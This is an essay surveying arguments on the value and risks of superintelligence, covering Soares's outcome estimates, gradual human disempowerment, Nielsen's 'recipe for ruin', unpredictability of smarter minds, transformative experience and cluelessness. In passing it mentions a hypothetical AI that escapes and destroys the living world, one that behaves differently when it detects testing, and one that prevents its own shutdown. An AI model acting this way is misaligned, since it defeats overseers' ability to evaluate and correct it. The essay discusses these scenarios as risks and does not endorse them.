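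The essay is a rare attempt to quantify the value of minds unlike ours. Soares sorted possible futures into seven grades, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and estimated how likely each was depending on who shaped the future. He called the numbers rough and unstable, but gave them because they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

He puts the chance of utopia at 100%, after rounding, if humans solve every problem of directing a superintelligence towards what they would ideally want. This is close to true by definition, because utopia is roughly the outcome they would ideally want.

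If humans never build a superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that an alien species eventually overpowers us, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens but outside their control does so, and a 20% chance that we keep our part of the universe. He thinks people would probably do fine if left alone, though more slowly and less well than they could have with a superintelligence's help.

Soares thinks a future run by aliens, with a superintelligence that serves them, would be much better than an empty universe but probably orders of magnitude worse than a future run by unassisted humans. Much depends on whether the aliens are conscious, because a civilisation in which nobody feels anything may have no value, however much it builds. He puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at between a quarter and a third, and says there is a one-in-four chance that his thinking on the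 subject contains a huge mistake.

He ranks misaligned AI last and expects it to leave a "valueless wasteland". Aliens would have evolved, as we did, so their minds would probably have more in common with ours than the minds of machines built with present methods. He also sees no reason why a mind that is good at achieving things must be conscious. He imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until a chosen result appears. Such a machine would be extremely effective without thinking or feeling. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* makes the same point with a parable in which an escaped AI burns the living world for fuel and fills galaxies with "bleak and desolate puppet-shows".

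Soares's reason for needing superintelligence matters much more on an impersonal view than on a person-affecting one. He expects the nearest aliens to be over 100 million light-years away, so they probably don't endanger anyone alive today. A century's delay would matter little on that timescale, so he can strongly want superintelligence and still want companies to stop building it.

### Losing influence to machines that do as they are told

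Suppose MIRI is wrong and every AI system does what its owner asks. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that we would know how to instruct a superintelligence sensibly even then. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, even without superintelligence or any sudden advance, people could lose control of their economies and governments because those institutions would stop depending on them.

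Today, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A customer can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the influence people have by being needed, because we have never seen an economy without it.

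AI could displace human workers without anybody intending it. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not. Students stop learning skills that machines seem likely to take over, which gives employers more reason to use machines. In one simplified model, wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a period of good wages would not show that workers were safe.

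Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue have less need to tax their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less answerable too. Obedient AI police would make the danger worse by removing another check on the government, because they wouldn't refuse orders.

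The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway shows that the outcome is not inevitable. It was a healthy democracy before it found oil and still is one. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, unlike people in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

If the state taxed the machines' profits and paid everyone an income, that would solve poverty but leave citizens entirely dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden." They also doubt that culture would protect people, because a belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

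In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. This could happen even if all the cures in Amodei's forecast arrived on schedule. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the technology is in use.

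Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen the problem but none that slow it down. Yet people who see a threat to their livelihoods organise and change governments, and the expectation of the machines alone may lead them to do so well before the machines arrive.

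Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that held back would lose ground to others. Rules that keep people in charge also cost money, so the temptation to evade them grows as AI becomes more useful. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance has to come while strikes and votes still work, and it has to succeed in most of the powerful countries. Even Jedlička expects that AI could bring major social conflict.

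### Knowledge that makes destruction cheap

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, describes a danger that would remain even if AI stayed obedient and people kept their influence. As people understand nature better, an ordinary person can do more good or harm with that understanding. Nielsen fears that somebody will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with a typical education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

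We know of no such recipe today. But before physicists understood the nucleus, nobody would have believed that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal.

Any number of people can use the same idea, so one dangerous discovery can give millions the means to do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred million would use a recipe for ruin. If only ten thousand specialists could follow it, the chance that any of them would use it is about one in ten thousand. If four billion adults could follow it, we should expect forty to use it, even though the share of people willing to do so hasn't changed.

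Nielsen thinks superintelligence would bring such discoveries much sooner. Alignment does not solve this, because a perfectly obedient system would help a doomsday cult as readily as it would help a hospital. He therefore thinks people are wrong to relax because they believe AI will not rebel. He thinks the important thing is how much power a system gives its user or itself.

Against this, Nielsen himself notes that over the past four centuries technology has given individuals far more power, yet violence between people has fallen and most of us are much safer than our ancestors. Laws, institutions and habits of cooperation have more than kept up with the danger. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what else people have invented. For example, a pathogen does little harm to a population that is already immune, and AI could help develop vaccines as well as weapons.

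Nielsen answers that some recipes might defeat any defence, and that discoveries might come too fast for institutions to adapt. He admits that the first claim is largely intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find it plausible because they know how much energy and complexity matter contains, while economists tend not to find it plausible. The claim is also hard to argue about in detail, because any recipe that a person can describe today did not take a superintelligence to discover, and anyone who had a convincing example would be wise to keep it quiet.

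He has not given up on the technology. He wants people to speed up work on safety along with work on AI, including kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply.

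## The case that its value cannot be known beforehand

Amodei expects a new intelligence to cure most diseases and MIRI expects one to kill everyone, but both think people can roughly predict what would happen before they build it. Others, including a novelist, computer scientists and philosophers, say that nobody can know, though they do not all mean the same thing by this.

The developers of the medicine designer might not know which outcome will occur, for example whether it will cure Alzheimer's disease or cause a fatal accident. They might know the outcome but not how good it would be. For instance, they could be certain that the system will double the human lifespan without knowing what life is like at 140. Or they might not know which outcomes are possible, because the system could do something nobody has thought of. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness.

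Each kind of ignorance needs its own argument. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she knows every number on the wheel and what each one pays, so she can calculate the expected value of a bet and judge whether it is a good one. This would be harder if the casino paid in a currency whose value she didn't know, or if the wheel could produce outcomes she didn't know about.

### Predicting a mind cleverer than one's own

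Vernor Vinge encountered the problem as a science fiction writer. He once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. According to a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the problem, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported that other writers had also begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

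In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a short proof. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions precisely and consistently.

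The proof moves rather quickly from predicting a program to being as intelligent as the program, since a person of ordinary ability could predict what it will do by running a copy. But a program must exist before anyone can copy it, so this doesn't help anyone decide whether to create it. The proof also allows a lot of partial knowledge. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance. *Vingean uncertainty* adds that in a very simple game, where people already know the best moves, no machine can surprise them by playing better.

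The standard reply is that we can often predict a result without predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he cannot guess the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but confidently expects Kasparov to beat a weaker player. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport can know where they will end up without knowing any of the turns in advance.

*Vingean uncertainty* demonstrates with an example that this is real knowledge. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and can only guess at its next move, so you give each of its twenty legal moves a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a strange move by Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed,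 while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

But you know that Deep Blue is trying to win. Yudkowsky says the airport prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants to get there, as well as on his planning ability and his knowledge of the city. If a stranger with unknown plans is driving, the passenger can't predict the destination from his skill. His skill only makes it more likely that they will end up wherever he wants to go.

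We can predict some things about a new mind without knowing its aim. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that the laws of physics at least exclude some futures. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that we could tell from an alien machine's pipes and cables that it was well designed, without knowing what it was for, and could see that it was gathering energy efficiently. But these predictions are about power, and they don't tell us whether a new mind will be good for us. Gathering energy is one of the things MIRI fears it would do.

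Bostrom suggested that we could predict more by finding out what the superintelligence's creators will value, since they should be able to influence its values. This works only if they succeed in giving it the values they intend, and MIRI's account of training is a reason to doubt that they will.

Even when people know an agent's aim, they can predict only the part of the outcome that the aim covers. The passenger cannot tell from the friend's wish to reach the airport whether the friend will knock over a cyclist on the way. Yampolskiy similarly says that most ways of reaching any desirable state are themselves undesirable, usually because of their side effects. This problem does not show up in chess because nothing off the board matters to the result. For a new intelligence, the standard reply works if people know its aim and the aim includes everything they care about, which is close to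 already knowing that the system is aligned.

### Knowing what will happen but not how good it is

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they have one chance to become a vampire. Their friends have all done it already. These friends drink the blood of farm animals, so they do not have to kill anybody, and they say they would never go back. But they cannot explain what being a vampire is like to someone who is still human.

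This reader knows fairly well what will happen to her and has good evidence that she will be pleased. According to Paul, she still cannot compare the two lives as she would want to, by what each would be like for her. She also has reason to distrust her friends' enthusiasm, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about most. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, does only the first. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk from 2014, Paul says that the value of the taste is "not defined" for someone who has never tried it, so that person has no number to put into an expected-value calculation. A bad choice of fruit matters little, but Paul thinks people face the same difficulty when they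 decide whether to have a first child, which can change both what they know and who they are.

Paul's solution is to choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become. Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate, that this solution found little favour. One objection is that if the unknown quality of a life can outweigh everything else about that life, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too.

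Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the problem, arguing that a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Most people have never suffered torture but know, partly from testimony, that it would be bad for them. Likewise, if thousands of people had entered a mysterious closet at a funfair and all had greatly valued what happened inside, it would be sensible to go in.

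People can also learn from observation. Anyone who watches a dog racing on a beach with its tail wagging can see that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce can make a good guess about whether they will like Vegemite, a very salty spread, before tasting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains Paul's reply that people who rely on such evidence are not choosing authentically, because they have not assigned the value themselves. Dougherty and colleagues seem right that this is a different objection, since a person can use other people's reports to find out whether her own preferences will be satisfied. They accept that big decisions remain hard for older reasons: the evidence is often thin or contradictory, and standard decision theory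 has no rule for how much weight to give to preferences that a person does not have yet.

### From one person to humanity

Paul's argument is about individuals choosing their own future experiences, and only part of it applies to humanity's decision whether to create a new intelligence.

We can recognize much of the good that people hope for without knowing what it would be like to experience it. A health minister can know that fewer children dying of malaria would be an improvement without imagining life after the disease. Authenticity also matters less in public decisions, which is why we would think poorly of a minister who set aside trial results because they did not help her imagine being cured.

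The argument applies better to changes in how people live. Suppose machines did all the necessary work and most people spent more time talking to them than to each other. We could describe that world in detail without knowing how good it would be to live in. Building a new intelligence also differs from becoming a vampire, which mainly changes the person who chooses it. A company that builds such an intelligence may change the lives of billions of people who had no say.

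Values could change too. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Understanding value change* that this possibility affects how to develop new technologies responsibly. If people who had grown up with the new minds approved of them, we would not know whether the minds had improved people's lives or made people easier to please. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes estimating how people's preferences will change and giving some weight to both the old and the new. But that requires data on people who have already gone through the change.

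The routes that Dougherty and colleagues describe are much narrower for a mind that nobody has met. The person deciding whether to become a vampire can at least ask friends who are vampires, but nobody can testify to what it is like to live alongside such a mind, and there is no society to observe. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the phrase "first contact with AGI", which describes the difficulty well.

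Existing, weaker AI systems partly reopen all three routes. Users can report whether a system helped them, researchers can observe its effects on a school or a laboratory, and anyone can reason from it to a more capable system. This is probably good evidence for benefits such as competent medical advice, since a better version of a helpful doctor is likely to be helpful.

Experience with weak systems is weaker evidence about the changes that worry people most. Dougherty and colleagues say that a kindergarten teacher who loves children has some grounds for expecting to enjoy parenthood. That is true, but the teacher goes home in the afternoon, while a parent is still responsible for the child. Similarly, people can switch off a weak system, so their experience with it may not tell them much about one they cannot switch off. The system's own testimony is also poor evidence, because its developers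 trained it to give answers that people like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a point about statistics by the philosopher Sarah Moss with an example in which half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who is not sure whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%. Similarly, we would not know from a long record of helpful AI systems how likely the next one was to be helpful if we could not rule out that it belonged to a different group.

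If progress is gradual, as Shah and colleagues expect, people could learn from each system before they met the next, but each system may also change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of love, which can transform a person through a series of steps, from a smile to coffee to dinner, none of which is transformative by itself. The people who approve the tenth step will have lived through the first nine, so their approval does not show that the people who took the first step would have agreed to the outcome.

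### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because they were not flammable and did not poison people. More than forty years later, other chemists realised that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists who introduced CFCs did not estimate the probability of this outcome because they had not thought of it.

We have reason to expect more of this from a new intelligence. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our minds. A novice cannot hold all of a strong chess program's possible strategies in mind, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. A general intelligence could act in a much wider domain than a chessboard. People in the tenth century could not have listed what people in the twentieth could do to them, even though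 both had the same kind of brain.

Suppose that the developers of the medicine designer list every outcome they can think of. On average, these outcomes are worth +10, in whatever units they use, and together they have 80% of the probability. The other 20% belongs to everything that is not on the list, which has an unknown average value, v. Then the expected value of building the system is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × v = 8 + 0.2v.

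The total is negative if v is below −40, which is four times as bad as the known outcomes are good. If one unit stands for a million lives, human extinction would be a loss of about 8,000 units, without counting future generations. Even a 0.5% chance of extinction would then bring v down to −40 and cancel the whole benefit, if the unlisted outcomes were otherwise harmless on average.

The size of the remainder also matters. If the developers give it 5% of the probability, v has to fall below −190 before the total turns negative. If they give it half, v only has to fall below −10. Nobody has a reliable way to choose this percentage. Past surprises are a rough guide, but they become less useful the more novel the intelligence is. Surprises can also be good, so v might well be positive.

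One way to get an answer is to set v at zero. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Carr has proposed a similar approach to Paul's problem, in which people treat the unknown value of a new experience as neither good nor bad. If we again extend the idea to outcomes that nobody has thought of, the total is 8, which favours building. But zero is still an estimate, and it is hard to see why it should be right for a mind that might be hostile and can look for weaknesses in our plans.

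Decision theorists call the discovery of new possible outcomes "awareness growth". Villiger notes that decision theorists and economists have studied it for decades, and that some see transformative experience as an example of it. A person cannot plan for a particular outcome she has not thought of, but she can expect to think of more outcomes later and take that into account.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when a new possible outcome comes to light. The rule makes room for the new outcome but keeps the relative odds of the old ones unchanged, so if a cure was three times as likely as a failure, it remains three times as likely. This is sensible when the new outcome has nothing to do with the others. But suppose the developers realise that the medicine designer might recognise when somebody is testing it and behave differently.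 A cure then becomes less likely relative to a failure, because their confidence in the cure came from the tests.

Expecting to become more aware can be a reason to wait. Suppose the developers think v is equally likely to be +60 or −140. Its average is −40, so building the system now has an expected value of zero. If a year's research would tell them which figure is right, they could build the system in the good case, for a total of +20, and abandon it in the bad one, for a total of zero. That averages +10, so waiting would be better unless the delay itself lost more than ten units of value. People who are unaware of an outcome usually cannot give two exact figures for it, so the example shows why it helps to be able to change course, but not how long to wait.

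### Whether unknown effects cancel out

A sceptic may object that this argument would apply to every act, because we never know most of the effects of what we do. The philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarise his argument that many acts affect which people will come to exist, and so have vast effects that nobody can trace. A driver who lets a man cross the road may delay the man by a few seconds and so change which child he later has, and that child may have thousands of descendants. The effects that the driver can foresee are tiny by comparison.

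In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) replies that such cases are not very troubling. Stopping for the pedestrian might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might driving on. The driver has no reason to think either is more likely, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and the driver can decide based on the foreseeable ones. This argument treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another, a method with known problems. For example, someone who cannot see a book might give it a one-in-two chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a one-in-five chance, because it could be red, green, blue, yellow or something else. Greaves thinks the method is much safer in cases like the driver's.

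Greaves finds a harder problem where people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, and those reasons point in different directions. A new intelligence is a clear example. More researchers should mean more cures, a system with odd aims might seize resources, and obedient machines might leave citizens with no influence over their governments. These possibilities don't simply cancel out, and someone who takes them all seriously may have no idea whether the overall effect would be good or bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves cannot separate the easy cases from the hard ones, which would make the problem more widespread.

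*Clues for Consequentialists* argues, more hopefully, that we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we cannot trace the effects of a single act. This works well for everyday acts such as keeping promises, which people have tried many times. Building a new intelligence is harder to classify. It could count as inventing a useful tool, which has mostly gone well for humanity, or as surrendering control to a stronger party, which has often gone badly.

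Some philosophers respond to this sort of evidence by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to claim to know the exact chance that the next object will be toothpaste. Giving a range is more honest, but it may not lead to a decision. If v could be anything from −100 to +100, the medicine designer is worth between −12 and +28.

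### What to do without knowing

One response is the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for delaying protection against it. Under its strict form, nobody should go ahead with a dangerous innovation until they have shown it to be safe. Only the strict form would clearly rule out building a new intelligence. Klotz reaches a similarly cautious view by arguing from evolution.

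The main objection is that not building it also has unknown consequences. A pandemic might arrive that only the medicine designer could have stopped. A rule against taking any option until it has been shown to be safe would forbid both building the system and refusing to build it. Defenders of precaution can fairly answer that not building is the more familiar option, since humans have lived without such minds for 300,000 years. But nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have existed for less than a century, so that record is less reassuring than it looks.

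Vinge objected, more practically, that a ban only ensures that somebody else builds the machine first. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, lists the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that he thought made a radical transformation of humanity inevitable. Vinge was oddly sure of what governments and companies would do before the machines arrived, given that he thought nobody could predict what would happen afterward. People do sometimes hold back from pursuing a technology. The first cloned sheep was born in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being.

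A second option is to make the best estimate one can and act on it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman, argues that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. This approach has some merit even when the figures are poor. Anyone who chooses by expected value and accepts the other figures in the example must act as if v were above or below −40, and it is better to state that guess so that others can criticise it.

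But the guess then determines the result. Developers who want to build the system can choose a mild v, its opponents can choose a terrible one, and neither side can show that the other is wrong. Putting both guesses into the same formula makes them look more scientific than they are.

The last option is to go slowly and keep other options open, for example by building weaker systems first and studying each one before making the next. This suits someone who expects to discover new possibilities, and it doesn't require a figure for v. But waiting harms some people, such as the seventy-year-old woman with cancer, who may not live to see the research finished. It can also close options, because a less careful rival may build the system in the meantime.

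People might also be able to learn what they need to know only by building the system, just as a person can learn what being a vampire is like only by becoming one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, called such changes "irrevocable". If a new intelligence could prevent people from switching it off, they would learn its value only when it was too late to act on that knowledge.

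## The case that benefit depends on institutions more than on intelligence

Measles still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly young children, although doctors have had a cheap and effective vaccine since the 1960s. Saving these children requires clinics, refrigerators, parents who trust the nurse and governments that will pay, not a new discovery. Some people think most of humanity's large problems are similar, and persist less because we lack knowledge than because we fail to apply it. On their view, the good that a new intelligence did would depend mainly on what people and organisations did with it, so studying only the mind itself would miss most of what determines its benefit.

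### From invention to benefit

The best-known version of this view comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, as earlier tools did. They reject treating it as "a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that AI could matter as much as either.

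They distinguish invention, innovation and adoption, which people often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into usable products, and adoption is the decision to use them. For the medicine designer, invention would produce a model that can work out which molecules might treat a disease. Innovation would connect the model to a drug company's laboratory and records. Before patients could benefit, adoption would require the company to reorganise its research, a regulator to decide what evidence to accept, and doctors to prescribe the drugs.

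In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that individuals start using a product fairly early, but organisations take decades to rebuild themselves around it. His example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners at first changed only the engine, replacing it with an electric one, which did not work well. It took them 40 years to learn to send power wherever a machine needed it and to arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

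If AI follows the same course, its benefits will not arrive suddenly at any particular level of intelligence. Narayanan thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better, because the remaining obstacles are mostly outside the laboratory.

One weakness of the comparison is that electricity could not help factory owners work out how to use it, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records and train the staff. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that gradual effects at first would not mean that AI will keep resembling past technologies. Narayanan allows for this, since he defends the framework only until some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. That is a large exception now that Amodei says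 AI systems are helping to build their successors.

Slow institutions also delay benefits more reliably than they prevent harm. A new vaccine needs the cooperation of regulators, manufacturers and clinics, but a cult could use one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin without anyone's approval.

In the latest statement of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take both points more seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and propose to study self-improvement directly. They still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the benefits more than the machines' ability will. They want many kinds of defence against misuse and accidents, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

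Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. One believes that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, a view they call "technological determinism". The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and asks only how to fit the technology to them. Someone in the second group might point out that clinical trials take years, and conclude that AI will not cure diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but think the useful work starts with questions such as whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

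Kapoor and colleagues give Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example of determinism. This is not quite fair, since he counts institutions among the limits on intelligence and wants much the same reform of drug testing as they do. Their real disagreement is about how such obstacles will be overcome. Amodei expects a new intelligence to find ways around most of them, while Kapoor and colleagues expect that people will have to change the institutions themselves.

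### Clever at what?

The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2025) of Stellenbosch University argues in *What Good Is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter of *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, that intelligence has many dimensions and that the worth of any ability depends on the setting. A desert ant, for example, can walk a winding path across bare sand and then head straight home. Most people could not do this, but the ability that serves the ant so well in a desert would be no use in a supermarket.

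When someone says a machine will be far more intelligent than people, we still have to ask which abilities it will have and which of them a given problem requires. De Villiers-Botha complains that hardly anyone asks these questions. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will end poverty or fix the climate, but they rarely explain how.

Some tasks also leave little room for extra ability. Narayanan's example is forecasting the weather a year ahead, which nobody will ever do precisely because weather is chaotic. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them. But he gives few examples, and the argument depends heavily on how many such tasks exist.

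He thinks that on most other tasks, people are limited more by their knowledge and tools than by their brains. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. He infers that people using AI could stay ahead of AI acting alone. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because although a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, the programs kept improving until the human had little to add.

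Intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine could be very good at some things and very bad at others, as current systems are. But this doesn't rule out a machine that exceeds people on every dimension that matters to a problem.

Recent progress has weakened doubts about whether current methods could reach high ability. De Villiers-Botha had such doubts, and as late as July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human science. Four months later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try many approaches and keep what works. It is still reasonable to doubt that AI will do as well on problems where that kind of checking isn't possible. When Kapoor, Narayanan and others gave AI agents open-ended research problems, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A computer also can't check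 whether a pension reform is fair, and that difficulty is not only technical.

### Puzzles and conflicts of interest

Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* lists curing intractable diseases, mitigating climate change and eradicating poverty among the things superintelligent systems could do. These are different sorts of problem. Curing a disease is a puzzle that almost everyone wants solved, and they will be better off when somebody solves it. Other problems involve conflicts of interest, in which people want different outcomes and may go on wanting them even after they understand the situation perfectly.

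Climate change is partly a puzzle and partly a conflict. Imagine ten equal countries, each deciding whether to cut its emissions. Cutting costs a country 5 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If all of them cut, each one gains

10 × 1 − 5 = 5.

But whatever the others do, a country that cuts gives up 5 units and gets back only 1 from its own effort, so it is 4 units better off if it leaves the cutting to others. If every government reasons this way, none of them cuts, and they all lose the 5 units they could have had. Each government has calculated correctly, so a more intelligent adviser would give it the same answer.

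A technical solution would be for inventors to lower the cost of cutting emissions from 5 units to 0.8. Each country would then gain by cutting regardless of what the others did, and the conflict would disappear. Cheap solar panels have already lowered the cost somewhat. A political solution would be for the countries to agree to fine any member that does not cut. A fine of more than 4 units would be enough, but someone would need the authority to collect it.

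A new intelligence would most obviously help with the first. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that there are probably few surprises left even there, because people understand the physics of energy so well that they will probably have at least considered anything a superintelligence might build. That seems plausible for the basic ideas, but most of the work can be in making a known idea cheap.

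Poverty is harder to end with inventions. A government that stays in power by paying its supporters may keep paying them even when it knows the money would do more good in village schools. Economic growth has still lifted many people out of poverty under bad governments, so better technology can help. But it doesn't settle who should get what, and no proof or benchmark result from 2026 has changed that.

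### Whether a cleverer adviser could settle them

Optimists can reply that advice, persuasion and coordination are products of intelligence too. In the 1970s, Egypt and Israel both wanted the Sinai peninsula, and any division of it would have left one of them dissatisfied. But Egypt mainly wanted its territory back, while Israel mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Their 1979 treaty returned the land and kept most of Egypt's army out of it. The dispute was partly a problem that negotiators could solve by working out terms that met both countries' main aims.

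A machine could search for such deals much more thoroughly than a diplomat, and could do so for every village dispute over water. It might also help check that everyone was keeping their word. People invented institutions such as insurance and the secret ballot, and a new intelligence might invent better ones. In the climate example, it might design a fine that all ten countries would accept.

This is a good reply, but it covers only conflicts where some available deal would leave both sides better off. A dictator who would lose a fair election may prefer the status quo to any deal a mediator could offer.

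Both sides in a dispute can also hire the adviser. Each side then argues better, but the dispute may not end any sooner. Narayanan points out that AI has made it much easier to file a lawsuit, which means more work for lawyers.

Persuasion has the same problem. Good reasons will persuade people who have misunderstood their interests, but the dictator understands that he benefits from staying in power. If a machine could talk him into resigning anyway, he might own it, and it could presumably also talk voters into keeping him.

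A machine that could collect the fine and force the ten countries to cooperate would itself be an unusually powerful institution. People would want to know what it aimed at and whether they could remove it, as they would with any other ruler. Optimists might hope for such a machine, and Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock a version of this hope. They say that writers on AGI treat it as an alkahest, the universal solvent that alchemists looked for, which will dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress".

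The institutional view has a similar weakness, because it assumes that people will keep control of the institutions. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He thinks people can refuse to deploy it that way, though he expects refusing to take hard political work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a company or country that refuses will fall behind one that doesn't. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and the essay asks what they would move to this time. If benefit depends on institutions, it matters a great deal whether the new intelligence would weaken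 the ones that now answer to people.

### Promises that attract money

It is odd that so many people describe the benefits with confidence if the route from intelligence to benefit is so uncertain. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a sociological explanation. Ordinary hype exaggerates what a product will do and usually leads to disappointment fairly soon. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague date, so nobody can check the promise now and the excitement can last for years.

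He calls such promises sociotechnical fictions. By "fiction" he means an imagined future, not a lie. People take it seriously because it comes from scientists and engineers, and they change what they do before anyone knows whether it is true.

Vagueness helps such a promise spread. If a company says it will build a machine that can do anything, an investor in hospitals and an investor in weapons can each picture what they want. Venture capitalists look for companies that might grow enormously, and they can accept years of losses, so a huge and distant promise suits them. Their money pays for research and draws attention, which makes the promise look more credible to the next investor. The company can also redefine general intelligence when it misses a deadline. This is harder to do with a narrow product such as insulin, which either controls blood sugar or doesn't.

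Belsunces Gonçalves worries most about the effect on politics. If a technology seems inevitable and might save civilisation, regulation looks like an obstacle, and investors start to seem like the right people to decide humanity's future, even though voters never gave them that job.

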